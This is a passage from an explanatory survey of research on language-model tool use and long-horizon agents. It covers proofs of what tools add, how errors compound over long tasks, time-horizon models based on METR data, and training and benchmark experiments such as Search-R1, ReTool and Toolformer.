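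The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm. To add up the numbers from 1 to *N*, a model could use the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 instead of a loop, which takes very little text, but Lin and Xu would count that as a different strategy. They therefore prove that some methods are out of reach without a tool, which is a weaker result than proving that the problems themselves are out of reach. The token count also doesn't include the program's running time, and a sandbox with a two-minute limit will stop a loop that needs an hour.

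Both proofs concern what a model could do, which it may not do in practice. In Lin and Xu's own experiment with a small model, the version with Python failed on 1.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems that the text-only version solved, although in theory it could have ignored the tool.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) examines how large a model must be to recall facts. Each fact has a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthplace" and "Germany". The values are arbitrary, so the model cannot infer one fact from another.

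A model without tools can recall only as many facts as its parameters can store. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings, and each setting gives one set of answers. If there are more possible collections of facts than settings, some collections have no setting that recalls them correctly. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

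In the paper's experiments, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Recording all four takes about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite measurements showing that language models store roughly two bits per parameter, so each person needs about 16 parameters and a million people need about 16 million. Large commercial models have far more parameters than that, so storage space alone does not explain why chatbots need search. Facts that change after training are probably a more important reason.

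With a lookup tool, a model doesn't have to grow with the number of facts it must recall. Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer, the usual design for language models, that can recall any number of facts with at most eight layers. The model identifies the attribute in the question, writes the start of a database query, copies the name into it, and copies the returned value into its answer. None of these steps depends on how many people are in the database. The model does have to grow with the number of attributes, since it must recognize each one.

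This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that training would produce such a model. It also assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that the database is always right, neither of which is true of web search.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) examines which tools let a model do something that a larger model could not do alone. Its proofs cover recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. If a tool has a finite number of internal states and exchanges messages from a finite list, a recurrent model can have the tool's whole behaviour built in. But an unlimited tape that the model can read and write makes it Turing complete, meaning that with enough time it can carry out any computation a computer can. The nearest equivalent in a chat product is the sandbox's file system, although real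 disks are finite and the proofs do not directly cover transformers.

### How errors add up

An agent needs the right tools, but it also has to get a long series of steps right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how hard this is. They assume that every step has the same probability *p* of being correct, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never repairs an error, so one mistake ruins the task.

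The probability of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and the probability of getting *t* steps right is *p*ᵗ. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, set *p*ᵗ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*t* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*H* is the horizon length, rounded up to a whole step. The table uses a success rate of 50% for the last column.

| Step accuracy | Success after 10 steps | After 40 steps | After 100 steps | Horizon length at 50% |
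|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 96% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model with 95% accuracy per step would usually get a single search right but would complete a forty-step report correctly only about one time in eight. This fits the contrast in 2023 between ChatGPT's tools and AutoGPT.

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly. For example, raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but makes the horizon ten times as long.

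The computer scientist Yann LeCun drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues trace to him. In 2023 he argued that errors must compound in a model that writes one token at a time. Each token has some chance of making a correct answer unreachable, so the chance of a correct text falls exponentially with its length. On this view, a million-token run would succeed half the time only if the model averaged fewer than 0.7 fatal errors per million tokens.

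The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the text never recovers from a mistake. A model can correct a wrong line later in its output, and a tool result can add information that its text did not contain.

### What repair changes

Suppose the model catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before the next step. A step then ends correctly if the model got it right at once or repaired it:

*p′* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

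If *p* is 0.99 and the model fixes nine errors in ten, *p′* is 0.999. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, even though the model still makes an initial error on 1% of steps. Tools that report errors can therefore make the horizon much longer. For example, if the model's code refers to a column that doesn't exist, Python stops with an error and the model can correct the name.

Errors that produce no message limit the gain. If half of all errors are silent, perfect repair of the other half raises *p′* only to 0.995, which gives a horizon of 139 steps. Better error messages for crashes cannot extend the horizon beyond that, so the model has to test its results to get further.

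Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the model still fixes nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in a hundred. Then *p′* is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9891, and the horizon is 64 steps, slightly shorter than with no checking. When errors are rare, most of the steps a checker examines are correct, so even a low rate of false alarms can spoil more steps than the checker fixes.

A tool can make a model more reliable at checking answers. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models, considers a model that has to judge whether *a* + *b* = *c*. Without a tool, the model has to memorize a table of sums. The paper proves that a model with a tool that checks addition does not have to memorize any of the table.

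Repair slows LeCun's exponential decline but doesn't remove it, because the errors that get through still compound. A reliable check between stages can do more. With a step accuracy of 0.99 and no repair, an attempt at a 690-step job succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so the model would need roughly 700,000 steps on average to complete it. If the harness divides the job into ten stages of 69 steps, checks each stage and repeats it until it passes, each stage takes about two tries and the whole job takes about 1,400 steps.

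This works only if the check is sound and a failed attempt can be undone. Undoing an attempt is easy for a draft program but impossible for an email customers have already read. Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was close to the ideal case, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow and a rejected step does no harm.

The simple formula, *p*ᵗ, should fit better when a task allows no recovery. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs, found that success fell roughly geometrically with length, as the formula predicts. The decline was steepest in the Cipher task, where one wrong edit near the start makes every later step wrong, however well the model reasons afterwards. The task's structure seemed to matter almost as much as the model.

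### Whether step accuracy stays constant

The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable. Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments that accuracy fell as a model's earlier errors built up in its context, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. If accuracy falls in later steps, a horizon calculated from the first few steps is too long.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested the assumption more directly, using chains of simple arithmetic where each result feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ran each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times extended to 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains but only 573 of 800 on the long ones. Those 24 steps were identical in both versions, so lengthening the task made the model less accurate on steps it could already do.

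In a later experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. This is another reason to divide a long job into stages, provided the result each stage starts from has been checked. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps of longer chains. Neither model used tools in these tests, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a working agent.

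### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human working time, known in statistics as a constant hazard rate. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

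Success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. This has the same form as *p*ᵗ, with minutes in place of steps. Ord's explanation is that long tasks contain many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, Ord's formula gives 19 minutes at 80%, while METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noisy data. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally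 a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, a larger gap than a constant hazard rate predicts.

People did not fit the model either. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. Ord compares the second figure with a prediction of 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4%. People therefore differ from a constant hazard rate by more than Ord calculated. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak performers.

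In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

Success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^((*t* / *T*₅₀)ᵏ)

This is the half-life model when *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The analysis put *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

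| Shape *k* | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 84% | 6% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 74% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 31% |

A lower *k* means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, and the lower success on short tasks matters for work that has to be reliable. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds if *k* is 1 and about 3 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

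### Does the risk really fall?

With a falling curve of this kind, a long-running agent that got through its first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in its second. Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of failure in every minute. The average success rate is 62% on tasks of 69 minutes and still 50% on tasks of 500 minutes, because the agent always completes the safe ones. If every task instead carried a 1% risk per minute, the rates would be 50% and 0.7%. The average for the mixed tasks therefore declines more and more slowly, although the risk within each task never changes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that even a risk that rises within every task can produce the same overall curve.

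Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If both succeed more often than that, the risk rises during the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. In the older of two data releases, the risk appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on the choice of tasks, and the apparent rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

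The test assumes that the opening minutes of a long task are no harder than a short task, an assumption that failed in the arithmetic experiment. METR's data could therefore mean that agents become less reliable as they work, or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points, which would help separate the two explanations.

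## Experiments on training models to use tools

Training can change both a model's step accuracy and the share of errors it fixes, the two quantities its reliability depends on in the repair formula. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sort tool-use methods into prompting (which leaves the model unchanged), supervised learning from examples, and reinforcement learning from rewards. They expect practical systems to combine all three. The first well-known experiment already used both examples and rewards.

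### WebGPT: copying people, then choosing the best answer

For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text browser and collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to answer questions. GPT-3 could not use the browser untrained because it had never encountered the commands, so they trained it to imitate the people's searches, clicks and quotations. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer.

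The best version browsed and answered each question 64 times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those of the demonstrators it had copied. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing among 64 attempts. Judges preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time, compared with 68% for answers chosen from 64 attempts. Combining the two methods brought no significant benefit over choosing among 64 attempts alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that a system with many attempts can visit more websites and evaluate what it found afterwards, although this requires 64 browsing sessions per question.

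### ReAct and PAL: prompting without training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page. With one or two examples, this method beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text game about household chores and by 10 points on a simulated online shop.

ReAct did less well on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. PaLM answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct, which let it search Wikipedia, and 29.4% when it reasoned without looking anything up. In a sample of failures, invented facts caused 56% of the errors without Wikipedia and none of the errors with it. But the model with Wikipedia made more reasoning errors, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% of its failures followed a search that found nothing useful.

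*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. In its household game experiments, performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the test task, and replacing words with synonyms could lower it. ReAct still showed that a model could run a tool loop after reading a few examples, but it gave weaker evidence that alternating reasoning with action improves planning.

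*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of solving school mathematics problems with OpenAI's Codex model. The model either wrote out the arithmetic or wrote a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. On the original problems, using code raised the score from 65.6% to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, the model solved 23.1% by writing out the arithmetic and 61.2% with code.

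They also compared 25 of the model's written solutions with its solutions to the same problems with small numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model usually set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong. Code removes only the arithmetic errors because, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter will still run a program that misstates the problem.

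### Toolformer's filter

Demonstrations are expensive, and people may not know where a tool would help a model. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a small model called GPT-J add tool calls to ordinary web text and kept only those that made the text easier to predict. One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The method has five steps:

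1. A prompt with a few examples asks the model to insert calls. Software finds the places where the model is most likely to start one, such as just before "29%", and samples several possible calls for each place.
2. The software runs the calls. Here the calculator divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29.
3. The software measures how well the model predicts the next few tokens of the original text in three conditions: with the call and its result, with the call alone, and with neither. The measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the actual text, so lower is better. Nearby tokens count most.
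4. The software keeps the call only if the result lowers the loss by at least a threshold τ, compared with the better of the other two conditions.
5. The surviving calls go back into the text, and the model trains on it.

The rule in step 4 is

min(*L*_nothing, *L*_call alone) − *L*_call and result ≥ τ

Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 5% with nothing added, 10% with the call alone and 80% with the call and its result. Counting only that token, the losses are 3.00, 2.30 and 0.22. Adding the result lowers the loss by 2.08 compared with the call alone, so the call passes a threshold of 1. The call alone has to be tested because it repeats the numbers 400 and 1,400, which might help the model even if no calculator ran.

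The filter scored tool calls by how much their results helped predict the next words, which is only an approximate sign that a tool was useful. It gave a low score to a meaningless calculation that divided 85 patients by the "23" in "23%". But it gave a fairly good score to a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", whose result was unrelated to the text and happened to make the next words more likely.

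After this training, the model solved 44.0% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark with tools and 15.0% with tool calls disabled. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 19.8% without tools. The method was inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. It also generated every call separately, so the training text had no examples of one tool's result becoming another tool's input. A model trained this way could learn when to use a calculator, but not how to base one search on the results of another. The tests allowed only one call per question.

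### Reinforcement learning on the whole loop

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a whole chain of tool calls. The model attempts a task with working tools, and a program checks the final answer. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in a run more likely if the run scored better than expected, and less likely if it scored worse. The model can learn when to search without demonstrations, because runs with useful searches tend to score higher.

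The text of each run also contains tool results, which the model did not write. A method called masking leaves them out of the update. In simplified form, the update is proportional to

Σₜ *I*ₜ · *A*ₜ · ∇ log π_θ(*y*ₜ | all earlier text)

*y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *A*ₜ measures how much better the run went than expected, and the last term is the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. *I*ₜ is 1 for tokens from the model and 0 for tokens from the tool. Without *I*ₜ, a successful run that retrieved a page about Germany would also train the model to write that page. Masking the page's tokens prevents this, and the model still reads the page and learns what to do after reading it.

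In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba to use a search tool, which returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each run received a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for good queries. They trained the models on questions from two datasets and tested them on seven.

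The best version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 43.1%. The same model averaged 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search, and 34.3% with search but without masking, so masking accounted for more than half of the gain over training without search. The choice of training algorithm mattered almost as much. When Jin and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, a common alternative, the average fell to 35.0%, although a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions did slightly better with GRPO.

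In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters to use a code runner on competition mathematics. They first rewrote worked solutions, replacing hand calculations with code and its output, and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for anything else, and no extra reward for code that ran without errors. The table gives the scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

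| Training | Code runner | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | No | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 26.7% on the 2024 problems. Imitation with code and reinforcement learning without code each raised the score to about 40%, and only the combination raised it much further. The combination also needed only 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for reinforcement learning without code. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference in 2024 is about eight problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

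By the end of training, about 98% of the model's responses contained code, and the average response length had fallen from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The sandbox returned error messages during training, and the model learned to correct its own programs, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

A single score for the final answer works less well when a task has no short answer to check. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a score is too coarse for tools with many different arguments. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader set of rewards for a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The model earned rewards for valid calls, consistent arguments and the correct final state of a database, and a judge assessed whether the result met the user's request. The developers randomly changed the names of tools and arguments so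 that the model wouldn't rely on memorized ones. They trained it on more than 150 kinds of simulated online services, a broader range than in most research, which *ToolVerse* (2026) describes as largely confined to code runners and search engines.

The right reward may also depend on model size. On a travel-planning benchmark, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that small models needed rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned well from a simpler scheme.

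### Better steps or better recovery?

A model could score higher on long tasks by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same partly completed tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and sampling 16 next actions from each version. The tasks were programming, where tests could score the code at every step, and FrozenLake, a small grid game where a program can calculate the exact value of every move.

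| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained version's next action was better | 46.8% of cases | 42.8% of cases |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% of cases | 65.7% of cases |
| Task completed after an error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Task completed after an error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In the repair formula, training raised *c*, the share of errors that the model fixes, but not *p*, its accuracy at each step. During training on the programming task, the score for whole runs rose while the average score for single steps fell slightly. The researchers created the errors by inserting a wrong action, so the model's natural mistakes may be harder to repair.

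Recovering from errors takes extra steps, so when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. This matters for a harness with a strict step limit, and even more for irreversible actions, because a model that gets better at fixing a bad database query may be no less likely to delete the wrong records. Varying the turn limit during training, a method they call BudgetMix, improved results across limits and reduced the decline in single-step performance.

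The experiment is also relevant to the "invisible leash", the theorem that reinforcement learning cannot add solutions the original model had no chance of producing. In earlier studies of single answers, the original model could catch up with the trained one if both made enough attempts. On these longer tasks, the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Its individual actions were not unusual for the original model, but the original model was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only sequences the original model had no chance of producing.

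### Tools that don't help

All these gains came from tasks that suited the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models with and without a tool on questions they could answer unaided. With the tool available, the share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Most of the harm therefore came from having the tool in the prompt, not from its results. The comparison shows that a harness can make a model worse by offering it a tool it doesn't need. But the effect varied widely between models and subjects, and Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, so the average is a poor guide to the best current models.

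Models also call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time and open models up to 37.5%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to make fewer calls also reduced calls on hard tasks that required them. Asking for reasoning first could be worse. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

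Training can address this more selectively. The method in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) ensures that some of the model's attempts at each question use no tools. If those attempts succeed, the algorithm can detect that the calls in other attempts were unnecessary. It also adjusts the penalty for calls to the difficulty of the question, so that the model still searches when it needs to. This adjustable penalty is a practical version of the penalty term λ in Xu and colleagues' formula, with a weight that varies by question.

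### From short tasks to long ones

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested whether practice on short tool tasks, like that used to train chat products, is enough to produce long-running agents. In their tasks, a model sorts, filters and transforms tables in 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step, it chose between two possible tool calls and wrote out its choice. The training used correct examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 20 tasks a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters completed.

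| Training | Tables in the prompt | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | All | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | Only those needed next | not given | 20 | 18 |
| Tasks of the same length | All | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The model trained on 4-step tasks completed all of them but none of the 16-step tasks. Compounding errors cannot explain this, because the model also did poorly when the researchers started it from correct intermediate points in the 16-step tasks. After step four, it chose the right call only 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Each step adds a table to the prompt, and the model had not been trained on prompts with so many. With the other tables hidden, its accuracy on the same steps was 98.3%.

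The skill therefore carried over to longer tasks, but the model could apply it only when something else selected the relevant information. In this experiment, a program with access to the correct next call selected it, and no real harness has that access. Hiding information during training did not solve the problem either. Models trained on 16-step tasks with the other tables hidden completed all 50 test tasks when those tables were also hidden during testing, but none of the 50 when all the tables were visible.

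A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of the 20 longest tasks when all the tables were visible, with no training on this kind of task. This suggests that larger, more capable general models need less practice at the exact task length. However, the model's earlier training may have included long tool tasks, so the result does not establish that training on short ones is sufficient.

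Training on longer examples has drawbacks too. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents that learned command-line work from examples of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. The 16K agent was the most persistent at recovering from problems, but it kept working on tasks that were already done. In some runs it wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the script trying to fix it. On one task it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for the 8K agent, and took almost twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to show how large the difference is, but the failed runs resemble the false alarms in the repair formula, where a checker spoils correct work.

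Better training also doesn't always help most on the longest tasks. *SERO* (2026) added a new training signal to an existing reinforcement learning method and tested the result on the household game from the ReAct experiments. In familiar settings, success on short tasks rose from 90.4% to 98.7%, while success on long tasks stayed at about 90%. In unfamiliar settings, success on long tasks rose from 83.5% to 87.3%. A task counted as long if its plan had seven or more steps, but many single turns in a chat product have more than seven.

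### One reward for many calls

A reward at the end of a run does not show which calls led to it. In the earlier example of a forty-step report with 95% step accuracy, about seven runs in eight fail. With one call per step, the average failed run contains about 38 correct calls and two mistakes. If every call in a run receives the same credit, the update makes the correct calls less likely along with the mistakes.

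Over many runs, training still favors correct calls because they occur more often in successful runs, but the signal weakens as tasks get longer. A correct first call leads to success 95% of the time in a task with two calls but only 14% of the time in the task with 40, so the algorithm needs many more runs to distinguish a good first call from a bad one.

Accurate scores for each step would solve this. In FrozenLake, where a program can calculate these scores exactly, Zhu and colleagues found that they largely removed the trained model's weakness under tight turn limits. On a benchmark of ordinary tool calls, which had no exact step scores, methods with more detailed signals did about as well as one that gave a single reward at the end.

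Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, try to estimate the missing scores with a method called CITA. They first examined where agents go wrong. Going back one step was too late to rescue 95% of failed runs, and going back four steps was too late for 76%. Where runs diverged, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative 49% of the time.

CITA trains a second model to estimate the probability that a task will eventually succeed if the agent makes a particular tool call next. Records of past runs contain only the calls that agents made, so the researchers built pairs of alternative calls from three sources. Some pairs came from real runs in which agents reached similar points and then used different tools. Others came from a simulator that assigns random reliabilities to tools and to the transitions between them, and the rest came from a language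 model that predicted how each choice would turn out. During training and use, the agent proposes several calls, and the harness runs the one with the highest estimate after weighting by the second model's confidence. The estimates also serve as rewards for each step.

The researchers tested CITA with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. It completed 49.7% of tasks on average and beat the best earlier method in each test by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Five earlier methods based on reinforcement learning or step rewards averaged only 23 to 28%, so step rewards do not guarantee a good result. CITA's average fell to 44.4% without the step rewards and to 38.6% without the simulated pairs. Part of its advantage comes from considering several calls before each action, which requires extra computation whenever the agent runs.

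GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged whether each run had succeeded by reading a record of it. This method can count a failed run as a success if the record looks plausible. Most of the other experiments avoided this problem by using tasks that a program could check, such as competition problems with numerical answers. Much of the work people give to agents cannot be checked this way. Two good market reports may have almost no sentences in common, and a customer's reaction to an email may come weeks later.

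Model size also limits what these experiments can show. Most of the recent ones used open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model already behaved differently from the smallest one. The experiments show that reinforcement learning with tools can produce large gains and can improve recovery from errors. They cannot determine how much of the progress from AutoGPT to the agents of 2026 came from such training, because none of them trained the same commercial model with and without tool practice.

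## Tests of performance as tasks get longer

A long task can be harder than a short one because it requires more knowledge, requires a better plan, or has more steps in which something can go wrong. Most benchmarks mix these causes. Sinha and colleagues, whose formula converts step accuracy into horizon length, designed an experiment that isolates the number of steps. Other tests are closer to real work, but it is harder to tell why a model fails them.

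### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues put a dictionary in the model's prompt that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each round they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and write down the new total. For example, if the words are "apple" (37), "chair" (−12) and "river" (58), in that order, the correct totals are 37, 25 and 83. Because the model is given the whole plan (the sequence of words) and all the facts (the dictionary), any mistake must come from carrying out the plan.

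They tried this on open models of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first round. Yet within 15 rounds, more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of them, contained at least one mistake. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 rounds to reach that point. To reach it in 15, the model's step accuracy must have averaged only about 95%.

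Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones from the same family. Every model had all the facts in its prompt, so this advantage didn't come from a bigger model's ability to store more facts, which is the usual reason size helps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may have spare internal circuits that compensate for one another's errors. They tried to get the same benefit by combining several answers to each question, but this helped far less than using a larger model.

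### Mistakes planted in the history

Accuracy also fell from round to round within a run. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because the model's own mistakes were accumulating in it. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, controlled what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy in round 100.

The scoring only checked whether the model had correctly added the new number to the previous total in the history, even if that total was wrong. After an incorrect total of 40, for example, the right answer was 98 if the next word stood for 58.

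Both explanations were partly true. Even with a perfect history, the models did worse in round 100 than in round 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers, an effect they call "self-conditioning". A text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Anthropic warns of a similar pattern, in which Claude stops making parallel calls after receiving results in separate messages.

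Length alone barely affected larger models. Open models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect in round 100 when their history contained no errors. Like smaller models, they got worse when errors were planted in it.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy in round 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the likely continuation, or the model may approach each round afresh because the software removes old reasoning from the context. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

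A harness can provide some of the same benefit. When the researchers removed earlier rounds from the context of models without reasoning, self-conditioning decreased, but asking these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Compaction can therefore reduce self-conditioning as well as save space, as long as the summary leaves out the mistakes.

The experiment also bears on Lee's explanation that AutoGPT failed because an early mistake by GPT-4 led to more. Sinha and colleagues did not test GPT-4, but by changing only the history, they showed that earlier mistakes can cause later ones in models that answer without reasoning. They report the same effect on more realistic tasks, including the household game and online shop from the ReAct experiments. In Zhao's arithmetic chains, longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the decline in performance, which suggests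 that length still matters separately from earlier mistakes.

### Hundreds of steps in one output

Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words at once and asked for a single total. They looked for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100.

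Among the commercial reasoning models of mid-2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing the size of the gaps. If every step is equally reliable and the model corrects no errors, 80% success requires a step accuracy of 99.81% over 120 steps and 99.99% over 2,176 steps, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would look the same on a test with one addition per question.

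Adding a list of numbers is a somewhat lenient test of length, since a model can add them in groups and combine the results, while in many agent tasks each step depends on the one before. The test was also unusual because a model with a code runner could leave almost all of it to a Python program of a few lines, which would add 2,176 numbers without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can take over much of this work, but point out that many steps are too loosely defined to program and that calling the right tools in the right order is itself a long task for the model.

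### Planning or execution

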